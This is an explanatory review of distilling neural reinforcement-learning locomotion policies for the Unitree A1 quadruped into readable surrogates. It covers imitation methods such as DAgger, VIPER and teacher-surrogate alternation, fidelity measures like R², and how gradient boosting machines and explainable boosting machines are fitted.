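# Distilling Neural Locomotion Policies into Boosted Trees and Formulas

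## What a locomotion policy computes and why people want to read it

A legged robot walks under the control of a policy, a function that takes the robot's current observations and returns the action its motors should carry out. Researchers now mostly obtain such policies by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. The resulting policy is nearly always a neural network. It often works very well, but nobody can tell by looking at the network why a leg moves as it does. One remedy is to record what the network does in many situations and fit a second model to the record, using a kind of model that people can inspect, such as a sum of small decision trees or a formula. It is far from obvious, though, that people can learn anything true about the network from the second model.

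### One control step

The Unitree A1 is a dog-sized robot with twelve motorized joints, three in each leg at the hip, thigh and calf. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024) trained policies for it that take between 49 and 52 numbers as input, depending on the gait. Fifty times a second, the network receives the twelve joint angles, the twelve joint velocities and the twelve numbers it output one step earlier. It also receives estimates of the body's velocity and the height of each foot, along with a commanded forward speed, turning rate and gait frequency. The remaining inputs indicate which pose in the planned sequence of foot contacts the robot last reached and how many steps ago it did so.

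Other designs use different inputs. DeFazio and colleagues' network receives foot-contact information only through the pose marker, whereas the policy in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) receives a yes-or-no contact signal. For rough ground, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added 108 measurements of the terrain around the robot's body. *Fiatlux* (2026), on a humanoid that climbs ladders, explains that the previous action is a useful input because it carries information about the state of the motors that the joint sensors do not provide.

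Twelve numbers leave the network. In the usual arrangement, which *KiVi* (2025) spells out, the control software adds them to a default set of joint angles, and the sums are target angles for the twelve joints. If the default is the standing posture, an output of zero simply means "stand". A low-level proportional-derivative (PD) controller then turns each target into a torque. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe this step as common practice and write it as

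$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q ,$$

where $q_{\text{des}}$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot q$ the measured joint velocity. The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, the second like a damper. DeFazio and colleagues set $K_p = 20$ and $K_d = 0.5$ and sent control signals at 200 Hz, four for every output of the policy. With those gains, a joint that is 0.1 radians short of its target and closing at 1 radian per second receives $20 \times 0.1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ newton-metres.

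A formula for these outputs therefore gives the set point of a spring, not a forecast of where the leg will be. With a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, a joint holding a load of 4 newton-metres at a standstill has to sit 0.2 radians away from its target, because only the gap produces torque. Joint targets remain the convention, but some researchers drop the spring. In *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let the network output torques directly at a high rate and reported better resistance to strong pushes.

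### How training produces the network

A policy $\pi$ may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability distribution over actions. The return is the total reward that the policy collects in an episode. Training usually maximises the expected value of a discounted version,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

in which $r$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At fifty steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. The designer writes the reward by hand. Rudin and colleagues used a weighted sum of nine terms. The main ones pay the robot for following the commanded velocities. Others penalise large torques, jerky targets and collisions, and one pays for longer steps.

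Policy-gradient methods climb towards a higher return by adjusting the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The current policy acts in simulation with some randomness. $\Psi_t$ scores each action, typically by how much more reward followed than expected, and the update makes actions with high scores more probable and those with low scores less probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the most popular of these algorithms for walking robots, clips the objective to discourage any single update from moving the policy far from the one that gathered the data. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each, updated the weights on the resulting 98,304 samples, and did this 1,500 times. The whole run simulated roughly 800 hours of robot experience and took under 20 minutes on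 one graphics processor.

Nothing in this procedure favours a tidy computation, because the reward depends only on behaviour. Rudin and colleagues' reward specified no gait, yet their policies always settled on a trot, often with oddities such as a dragging leg or a strange body height. They removed these by retuning the reward. An engineer might well want to know which inputs made the leg drag, but can't tell from the trained weights.

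### Why nobody can read it

These networks are small. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, put the usual depth at two to five hidden layers. *Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* (2026) describes a typical network, with 53 inputs, hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and 16 outputs. That already makes 193,936 adjustable numbers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all 53 inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Each unit in the second layer does the same with all 512 results, and later layers continue the pattern. The effect of one knee angle on a joint's output therefore depends on the values of all the other inputs, and no hidden unit has a meaning that anyone assigned to it. Anyone with the network can print every weight, but it is hard to work out from the weights how the policy behaves.

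Acero and Li take the networks' modest depth as a sign that the mapping from observations to actions may be simple enough for trees or additive models to capture. This is a decent reason to try, but not much reason to expect success, because a network with few layers can still compute a complicated function when each layer mixes all of its inputs. Only fitting the simpler model can show whether it captures the mapping.

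The demand for readable policies comes mostly from people responsible for the robot. Acero and Li consider black-box networks arguably unsuitable where someone has to certify a system's behaviour. They give the example of a certifier asking what value an observation would have needed for a joint command to pass a certain level. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) adds debugging and legal compliance as reasons for wanting readable policies. Testing meets part of this demand, because an operator can measure how often the robot climbs stairs successfully, but the success rate doesn't show which sensor reading would make the robot fail.

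A person reading a policy may want a global explanation, which describes the policy as a whole, for instance how the hip command varies with commanded speed across all situations. A local explanation accounts for one action in one situation, as an investigator would want after a fall. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) records this as a standard distinction of scope. Zachary Lipton's simulatability is stricter than either, because it requires that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs to the output in reasonable time. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than two days to work through a single control step of the racing network.

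### Teacher and surrogate

Distilling a neural policy into a readable one means training a readable model, the surrogate, on states labelled with the actions of the trained network, the teacher. Researchers start with a network because policy gradients need a policy whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. In a decision tree, a small change to a split's threshold either leaves the output for a given state unchanged or makes it jump. Other search methods can learn a readable policy without a teacher. Saulières, who covers the literature up to 2024, counts 54 works that produce a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate. Of those 34, half use decision trees and only two use equations.

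The idea is older than its use in robotics. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained small networks to reproduce the outputs of large collections of models, which they called model compression. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized the name distillation in 2015, and a year later Andrei Rusu and colleagues applied it to policies. In all of this work the copy was another network, which was smaller and took less compute to run but was no easier to read. That changed around 2018, when a method called VIPER extracted decision trees from game-playing networks and another group extracted programs from a driving network.

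The driving study, by Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, shows what a readable policy can look like. They first trained a network to drive a simulated racing car from 29 sensors. Then they wrote a "sketch", a grammar of permitted programs. Theirs allowed if-then-else branches that each end in a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a textbook feedback rule that reacts to the current error, its recent sum and its rate of change. The sketch left the branching conditions and the constants open. Their search tries program shapes, shorter ones first, tunes the constants of each, and picks the program $e$ with the smallest distance from the network $e_{\mathcal N}$,

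$$d(e_{\mathcal N}, e) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal H} \lVert e(h) - e_{\mathcal N}(h) \rVert ,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is a set of recorded sensor histories. After each round the current program drives the car, and some of the situations it gets into join $\mathcal H$ together with the network's answers to them. Without that step the record might never contain a car heading for a wall, since the network does not steer into walls, and the program would get no guidance exactly where it needs it. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

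The program that controls acceleration uses two of the 29 sensors. When the car's position reading is within 0.001 of the track's centre, the program adjusts acceleration to bring the engine-speed reading towards 0.44, and otherwise towards 0.40, with the same three gains in both cases. A person can run it with a pocket calculator, so it passes Lipton's test. The programs completed their laps but performed worse than the network, though they drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred better to tracks not seen in training.

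How far this carries over to legged robots is doubtful. The readable structure came largely from the sketch, which was written by people who already knew that PID control suits a car. The programs also only had to set steering and acceleration, while a quadruped's controller has to coordinate twelve joints. In 2024, Acero and Li fitted boosted trees, additive boosting models and formulas to networks for four gaits of the A1, a quadruped robot.

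### Explaining the network or replacing it

An engineer can keep the network in control and use the surrogate to understand it. The surrogate then has to agree with the network, and for the same reasons, in the states the robot reaches under the network's control. Alternatively, the engineer can replace the network with the surrogate. The surrogate then no longer has to match the network, and an explanation read from it is true of the running controller by construction. The engineer still has to show that the robot stays on its feet and follows commands, including in unfamiliar states that it reaches because of the surrogate's own small errors.

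Evidence that a surrogate can replace a policy is weak evidence that it describes the policy well, and vice versa. A surrogate that walks better than its teacher by doing something different is a good controller but a misleading description of the teacher. Another may match the teacher to within half a degree, and so describe it rather well, yet still tip the robot over after three strides because the errors build up. Acero and Li claim both uses for the same models, so their results need to be judged separately for each. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (not the locomotion researcher of that surname) has argued that users in high-stakes settings should run readable models in the first place, which favours replacement.

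The measures differ accordingly. Take one joint and $N$ recorded states, and let $a_i$ be the teacher's action in state $i$, $\hat a_i$ the surrogate's, and $\bar a$ the teacher's average. The squared error in one state is $(a_i - \hat a_i)^2$, and R² compares the sum of these errors with the spread of the teacher's own actions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - \bar a)^2}.$$

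A perfect copy of the teacher has an R² of 1. A surrogate that always outputs the teacher's average action scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. R² divides the squared error by the variance of the teacher's actions because an error of 0.05 radians is trivial for a joint whose target ranges over 0.8 radians but serious for one whose target barely moves. A high R² can make a surrogate seem slightly more accurate than it is. At an R² of 0.99, the typical error is still a tenth of the standard deviation of the teacher's actions.

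Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's actions match the teacher's in the same states, and R² is one way to measure it. Performance is how well a policy does the task when it controls the robot, usually measured by the return. Faithfulness is whether an explanation read off the surrogate is true of the teacher. These terms are used loosely, and Cheng and colleagues treat fidelity and faithfulness as a single measure. For walking robots, a surrogate can easily have high fidelity without being faithful, because the inputs overlap. A joint's current angle and the command it received one step earlier carry much of the same information, so a surrogate can reproduce the teacher's outputs with an excellent R² while relying on one of them where the teacher relies on the other. An explanation read off that surrogate would be wrong about the teacher.

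## Collecting the states and actions to imitate

The easiest way to collect examples for a surrogate is to record each state the teacher visits while walking and the action it takes there. Fitting a model to these examples is called behavioural cloning. A surrogate trained this way tends to fail when it controls the robot by itself. Alternative methods differ from behavioural cloning mainly in which states they record and how heavily they weight each one in the fit.

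### Why copying the teacher's own walk fails

A good teacher keeps the robot walking well, so its recorded data contain hardly any states in which the body leans too far or a foot has just slipped. If the surrogate sets one knee slightly wrong, the robot moves off the paths the teacher took. The surrogate has fewer examples to go on there, so its next error is likely to be larger. This difference between the states in the surrogate's training data and those it encounters when it acts is called distribution shift. A walking policy has an additional weakness because one of its inputs is its previous action, so any error directly becomes part of the next state.

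Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Take an episode of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. If the surrogate $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the teacher $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the teacher visits, then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon .$$

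The surrogate stays on the teacher's path until its first mistake. It has $T$ chances to make that mistake, each with a probability of about $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, every later step has the maximum cost of 1, which adds at most $T$. For a 20-second episode at 50 steps a second, $T$ is 1,000, so an error rate of one in a thousand already allows an extra cost of $\varepsilon T^2 = 1{,}000$, which is total failure.

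That is a worst case, but it is worth taking seriously. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its previous prediction as input. Suppose the model errs once in a thousand steps when given the correct previous item. By the paper's formula, it makes about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps when it runs on its own predictions, compared with one if errors did not feed back.

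More data of the same kind does not help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart round a floating track, and a linear controller learned to copy the steering from the screen image. Ross and colleagues found that extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained to copy a planning program often left Mario stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from further back, so the data had no example of getting away from a wall.

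### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. In its plain form it goes like this:

1. The teacher controls the robot, and each state goes into the dataset with the teacher's action.
2. The engineer fits a surrogate to the dataset.
3. The surrogate controls the robot. In every state it reaches, the software also computes the teacher's action and stores it, but the robot carries out the surrogate's.
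4. The new pairs join the old ones, and the engineer fits a new surrogate to all of them.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineer keeps the surrogate that does best in validation.

If the first surrogate tends to lean left, the next round of data will include many states in which the robot leans left, each paired with the action the teacher would use to straighten it. The old data stays in because the surrogate still has to walk normally once it has recovered. On the kart track, where a round was one lap of about 1,000 data points, the controller almost never fell after five rounds and never after fifteen. The method suits distillation even better than games with a human teacher, because a network can label as many states as needed, with very little compute for each.

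The corresponding bound is

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon' + O(1) .$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate, over the states collected in all rounds, of the best surrogate of the chosen kind, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. When a single wrong action can cause a fall from which the robot cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. On the A1, one action lasts only 20 milliseconds, so a good teacher can probably recover from most single errors, though not from one made when the robot is already tipping over.

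The proof also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, with unlimited data in each round, and the measure of error to be strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) over the candidate surrogates. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) point out in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that decision trees break this convexity condition. Boosted trees and searches over formulas break it too. Counting any different action as an error makes sense for the buttons of a game controller, but a surrogate that outputs joint angles almost never matches the teacher exactly, so $\varepsilon'$ would be close to 1. Ross and colleagues have a version for other measures, such as squared error, but it requires that the task cost never exceed that measure, and the cost of a fall can easily exceed the squared error in a knee angle. The theory therefore gives a good reason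 to use DAgger on a walking robot, but it does not guarantee that the surrogate will walk.

While DAgger collects data, the teacher can optionally act on a random share $\beta$ of the steps. This option matters for legged robots because early surrogates are poor and, acting alone, may spend most of an episode in states that a better surrogate will never reach. In Mario, where a full stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 long, the average distance was 3,030 when the teacher's share was halved each round and 2,980 when the teacher acted only in the first round. The gain is small, and Ross and colleagues suspect it arose because the unaided surrogate filled the dataset with moments when Mario was stuck in the same place. Reducing the teacher's share by only a tenth each round slowed learning considerably. For the bound to hold, the average of $\beta$ over all rounds has to approach zero as the number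 of rounds grows.

### Ten minutes of walking

Acero and Li report that plain DAgger gave them unstable gaits on the A1. They think that many more episodes might have solved this, at a possibly prohibitive cost, but they give no figures. What they did instead was to alternate teacher and surrogate on a fixed schedule. In each episode the teacher acts on every $n$-th step, with

$$n = \lceil \text{episode}/4 \rceil ,$$

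and the surrogate acts on all the others. The dataset gets the teacher's action for every state, whichever of the two was in control. After each episode they refit the surrogate to everything collected so far. There are 30 episodes of 1,000 steps for each gait.

| Episodes | $n$ | Alternation ratio (teacher's share of steps) | Surrogate steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
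| 9–12 | 3 | 33% | 2 |
| 13–16 | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| 17–20 | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| 21–24 | 6 | 17% | 5 |
| 25–28 | 7 | 14% | 6 |
| 29–30 | 8 | 12.5% | 7 |

At 50 steps a second, the 30,000 steps amount to ten minutes of simulated walking. Acero and Li contrast this with the 205 hours of simulated experience used to train each teacher. The ten minutes are a fair measure of the extra experience distillation requires, but the surrogate still depends on the 205 hours because every label comes from the teacher.

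Averaged over all episodes, the teacher's share is

$$\frac{4\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15+\tfrac16+\tfrac17\right)+2\cdot\tfrac18}{30} \approx 0.35 ,$$

so the teacher took about 35 per cent of all the actions. The surrogate never had an episode to itself. Even in the last two episodes it acted for at most seven steps in a row, or 0.14 seconds, before the teacher intervened. That is a fraction of a stride. An error that builds up over several strides would have had trouble developing under this schedule, and the dataset may well lack the states that such an error leads to.

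For random mixing, Ross and colleagues can bound the difference between the states under shared control and those under the surrogate alone only if $\beta$, the teacher's probability of acting at each step, is below $1/T$. With $T = 1{,}000$ steps, the teacher would have to act less than once per episode on average, but in Acero and Li's last episodes it acted 125 times. Acero and Li acknowledge that their training data never included the surrogates acting alone. Their boosted trees and additive models still walked alone through full test episodes, so the gap in the data did not prevent accurate surrogates from walking in simulation. The formulas managed no more than a couple of gait cycles.

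The teacher trained on forward speeds from −1 to 1 metre per second and on turning commands, but the dataset covers a narrower range, with speeds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A tree cannot place a split beyond the values in its data, so a boosted-tree surrogate responds to a command of 1 metre per second just as it does to 0.75, and to a command to walk backwards just as it does to a command of zero. If the speeds repeat in the order Acero and Li list them, the last two episodes, which have the least help from the teacher, are also the slowest, at 0 and 0.25.

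To measure fidelity, Acero and Li set aside 20 per cent of the dataset as a test set. They do not state how they chose it, which matters because neighbouring states are 0.02 seconds apart and nearly identical. If the test states are a random draw, about 96 per cent of them have at least one direct neighbour in the training data ($1 - 0.2^2$), and a surrogate can score well by reproducing the neighbour's action. Holding out whole episodes would be a stricter test. Since the split is unknown, it is safest to treat their fidelity scores as somewhat too high.

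### Weighting states by what a mistake costs

DAgger counts every state equally, and in many tasks most states hardly matter. In the video game Pong, the paddle can be almost anywhere while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. VIPER, the tree-extraction method that Bastani and colleagues developed, gives more weight to states of the second kind. For this it needs the teacher's Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the teacher from then on, and $V(s)$ is the same quantity when the teacher chooses the first action too. The weight of a state is

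$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a) ,$$

the reward that the worst available action would throw away. It is close to zero if every action leads to much the same result.

Like DAgger, VIPER begins each round by running the current tree and adding the states it reaches to the dataset, labeled with the teacher's actions. It then samples states from the dataset with probability proportional to their weights and fits a decision tree to the sample using a standard algorithm. After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in cross-validation.

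Bastani and colleagues constructed a small example to show that counting errors can be badly misleading. An agent stands in a corridor with the largest reward through an exit near the left end and a reward almost as large at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher at every step but one, yet it walks past the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right describes the teacher very poorly, disagreeing at almost every step, but earns nearly the full reward. Counting disagreements favours the first policy, while adding up the reward that each action loses favours the second. VIPER's weight is a rougher version of that sum because it uses the worst action instead of the one the tree picks, but this lets VIPER compute it before there is a tree.

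In Pong, the weighting let VIPER reach a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. The smaller trees are also much quicker to verify formally.

It is hard to do the same for a quadruped. Pong has three actions, so finding the worst one takes three evaluations of $Q$. The A1's action is a set of twelve continuous numbers, and the worst combination would probably be one that no reasonable surrogate would output, such as every joint at its limit. A weight based on it has little to do with the small errors that surrogates make. The usual teachers also lack a Q-function, because PPO learns how good each state is but not how good each action is in that state. Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the teacher's probability for an action in place of $Q$. That works for a short list of actions. With the bell curve that PPO normally uses for continuous actions,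 the logarithm falls without limit as the action moves away from the centre, so there is no minimum to take. They did extract a tree from a PPO teacher for a simulated running robot with continuous actions, but it had 9,757 nodes.

A weighting that does work with continuous actions comes from Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*. Their teacher decides every minute how far an offshore wind farm should depart from its scheduled output, and their surrogate is an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a boosted model restricted to a sum of functions of one or two inputs. They multiply each squared error by a weight that depends on the return $g_i$ that followed:

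$$\text{loss} = \frac{\omega(g_1)\,(\hat a_1 - a_1)^2 + \dots + \omega(g_N)\,(\hat a_N - a_N)^2}{N} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded states. In the experiments $g_i$ is the extra profit over a simple price-threshold rule, because in some situations every controller loses money and the raw return would reflect bad luck. The function $\omega$ is an exponential, which keeps all the weights positive.

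The weighting left R² unchanged at 0.57 and lowered the average cost from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour. Bruninx and colleagues rightly call the improvement relatively small. Both EBMs used only terms an expert could justify. An unweighted EBM with all its terms lowered the cost to €0.36, so the choice of terms mattered far more than the weights. All the data came from running the teacher, as in cloning. That is less risky for a wind farm than for a robot, because the wind farm's episodes have 15 steps rather than 1,000 and its controller has no influence on the wind.

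Another reason to doubt that this weighting would help a robot walk is that a high return shows only that things went well after an action, not that the action mattered. In a steady trot, nearly every step has about the same return. The states just before a fall have low returns, so an exponential weight would make them count for less, even though the surrogate most needs to get them right. Bruninx and colleagues mention that the teacher's Q-function could supply the weights instead. Using such a function to compare the teacher's action with the surrogate's would come closer to what a walking robot needs.

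### Adding noise to the teacher

Another way to get recovery data is to keep the teacher in control and add random noise to its actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student seminar project, does this with a teacher that balances a pole on a moving cart. The noise pushes the pole towards falling, and the dataset records how the teacher recovers. A decision tree of depth 7, fitted to this data, kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

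The result is weak evidence that the noise helps, because Al-Tamari and Kadour report no run without it. They also collected extra data from the first moments of each episode and gave the tree an input that combines the pole's angle with its angular velocity, both of which could also have helped. One of their numbers must be wrong as well, since they describe the pole as swinging between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians when an episode is supposed to end at 0.209. Adding noise is still attractive for legged robots because an untrained surrogate never has to control the robot. But a surrogate's errors, unlike the noise, usually aren't random. A surrogate that always lifts one foot too little drifts in the same direction at every stride, and brief random disturbances may never take the teacher to the states that drift leads to.

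### How the methods compare

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They fitted roughly 40,000 surrogates (linear models, two kinds of decision tree and very small networks) to existing teachers, using 50,000 or 100,000 samples each. The same code performs cloning when run for one round, DAgger when run for several, and Q-DAgger when it uses VIPER's weights. To compare tasks, they rescaled every return so that random actions score 0 and the teacher scores 1.

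DAgger clearly beat cloning on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on four simulated robots that run, hop or swim. On the simple tasks, the surrogates almost always matched their teachers. On the robots, even DAgger's surrogates did worse than their teachers on average. Q-DAgger performed best on Atari games, but Kohler and colleagues did not test cloning there. They could not run Q-DAgger on the robots because those teachers have continuous actions, so the study does not show whether Q-DAgger's weighting would help with locomotion.

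The tests on these robots are the closest thing to an independent check on Acero and Li's choice of method. Kohler and colleagues let the surrogate act alone in every round after the first, the same procedure that gave Acero and Li unstable gaits. But they had at least 50,000 samples where Acero and Li had 30,000, and their robots have two to six motors instead of twelve. They also didn't test alternation. Alternation may be a good way to save data, and plain DAgger may catch up when given more of it, as Acero and Li acknowledge.

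In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) argue against imitation when the surrogate has to be small. A small tree often can't reproduce a complicated teacher's behavior, so it visits different states. The dataset still contains all the states the teacher visits, and the tree uses its few splits on states it will never reach. Vos and Verwer instead search directly for the tree with the highest return, and they found that VIPER's trees did worse than the best trees of the same size. Their search needs a complete table of what every action does in every state, which is available for a small puzzle but not for a quadruped.

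Their objection applies only if the surrogate is meant to replace the teacher. For someone who wants to explain the teacher, the states the teacher visits are the ones that matter, and data from the surrogate's own mistakes uses up the model's capacity. An engineer with both aims would do better to fit two surrogates, each to its own dataset. Acero and Li fitted one surrogate of each kind per gait, to states that the teacher and surrogate had produced together.

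## Fitting boosted trees and additive boosting models

Fitting a surrogate to the dataset is ordinary regression. Each row holds about fifty observations and the teacher's command for one joint, which the model has to predict. Acero and Li used two kinds of model, both built from small decision trees. A gradient boosting machine (GBM) adds up trees that can each combine several observations. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) restricts each tree to one or two observations, so a person can plot the finished model as a set of curves and heat maps.

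### Regression trees and boosting

A regression tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, such as whether the commanded speed is below 0.375 metres per second, with a fixed number at the end of every branch. The tests divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and the output is the same everywhere inside a box. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, writes a tree with $J$ end points, or leaves, as

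$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} b_j\,\mathbf 1(x \in R_j) ,$$

where $R_j$ is a box, $b_j$ is its number, and $\mathbf 1(x \in R_j)$ equals 1 if the state $x$ lies in the box and 0 otherwise. To grow a tree, the software tries thresholds on every input, keeps the split that reduces the squared error most, and repeats the search inside each of the two parts. The number in a box is the average target of the training states that fall into it.

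A single tree can follow a smoothly changing joint command only as a staircase, and a fine staircase in several inputs at once takes a very large tree. The one that Bastani and colleagues extracted for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. Boosting uses many small trees instead. It starts by predicting the teacher's average action in every state. The differences between the teacher's actions and the predictions are the residuals. The software fits a small tree to the residuals, adds a fraction of that tree to the model, computes new residuals and fits the next tree to those. With a learning rate $\nu$ for the fraction, Friedman's update is

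$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu \sum_{j=1}^{J} \gamma_{jm}\,\mathbf 1(x \in R_{jm}) ,$$

where $F_m$ is the model after $m$ trees and, for squared error, $\gamma_{jm}$ is the average residual in box $j$ of tree $m$.

Suppose a teacher's thigh command is 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 radians in four states that differ only in commanded speed. The model starts by predicting the average, 0.6, so the residuals are −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 0.40. The best tree with two leaves puts the first two states in one leaf, with a value of −0.3, and the last two in the other, with a value of 0.3. At a learning rate of 0.5, the model adds half of each leaf's value to its predictions for the states in that leaf.

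| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's command | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | |
| Average only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| After one tree | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| After two trees | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.0625 |

The second tree splits in the same place. The largest residuals then belong to the slowest and fastest states, so the third tree separates one of them from the rest, adding another step to the staircase. With a learning rate of 1, the first tree alone would have reduced the error to 0.04. Smaller learning rates need more trees, but *Ensembles*, a chapter in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, recommends them to guard against overfitting, which means reproducing accidents of the training data.

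The "gradient" in the name refers to the residual, which is the direction that lowers the squared error fastest. Friedman's method also works with other measures of error. For absolute error, each tree learns only the signs of the residuals, and each leaf gets the median residual, which makes the model much less sensitive to outliers. This can also be a drawback for a walking robot, because some of the outliers may be the rare states in which the teacher makes a large correction to prevent a fall.

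### Additive models and the EBM

A GBM's trees mix inputs freely. A generalized additive model (GAM), which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the 1980s, gives each input its own function and adds the results:

$$g(\hat y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(x_j) .$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction for a state with $p$ inputs, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve that gives one input's contribution. The link function $g$ adapts the model to other tasks, such as predicting probabilities. For joint commands, $g$ is the identity, so the sum on the right is the predicted command.

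An EBM is a GAM that gets its curves from boosting. As InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of the library that Acero and Li used, describes it, training goes through the inputs in rotation. The software fits a tiny tree to the residuals using only the first input and adds a small fraction of it to that input's shape function. It then does the same with the second input, and so on to the last, after which it starts again. Because all the trees for one input test nothing else, they add up to a single curve. PiML's *Explainable Boosting Machines* notes that these curves are piecewise constant, so each one is really a table with one number for each interval of the input. After the curves, the software looks for pairs of inputs that explain what is left of the error, and it boosts a two-dimensional table for each pair that it selects:

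$$\hat a = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{i,j}(x_i, x_j) .$$

Rotating through the inputs matters when they are correlated, as a joint's angle and its previous command are. A procedure that always picked the better predictor might give nearly all the credit to one that was only slightly better. Taking a small step on each input in turn divides the credit between them. InterpretML presents this as a way to reduce the effects of correlation, and it does make the curves less arbitrary. But the division still does not show which input the network relies on.

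According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, pure rotation was the library's default only until version 0.5.0. Since February 2024, most steps go to the input with the largest expected improvement, and an initial phase smooths the curves. InterpretML warns that the change may alter the learned curves, so an engineer who refits an EBM to the same walking data after an update may interpret the same policy differently.

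By default, the software fits 16 copies of the model to different subsets of the data, averages their tables and uses the spread between copies for error bars. These bars are probably too narrow for walking data. Successive states are nearly identical, so random subsets drawn from one walk are less independent than the error bars require.

Computing an action means looking up one number in each table and adding them. Take an EBM for the front left hip with a constant of 0.02 radians and only four terms. In the current state, suppose that the table for the previous hip command gives 0.09, the one for foot height −0.03, the one for commanded speed 0.01, and a table for a pair of inputs 0.02. The command is

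$$\hat a = 0.02 + 0.09 - 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.11 \text{ radians} .$$

The list of contributions, sorted by size, is a local explanation of that action. Acero and Li show one for a hip command in the pacing gait.

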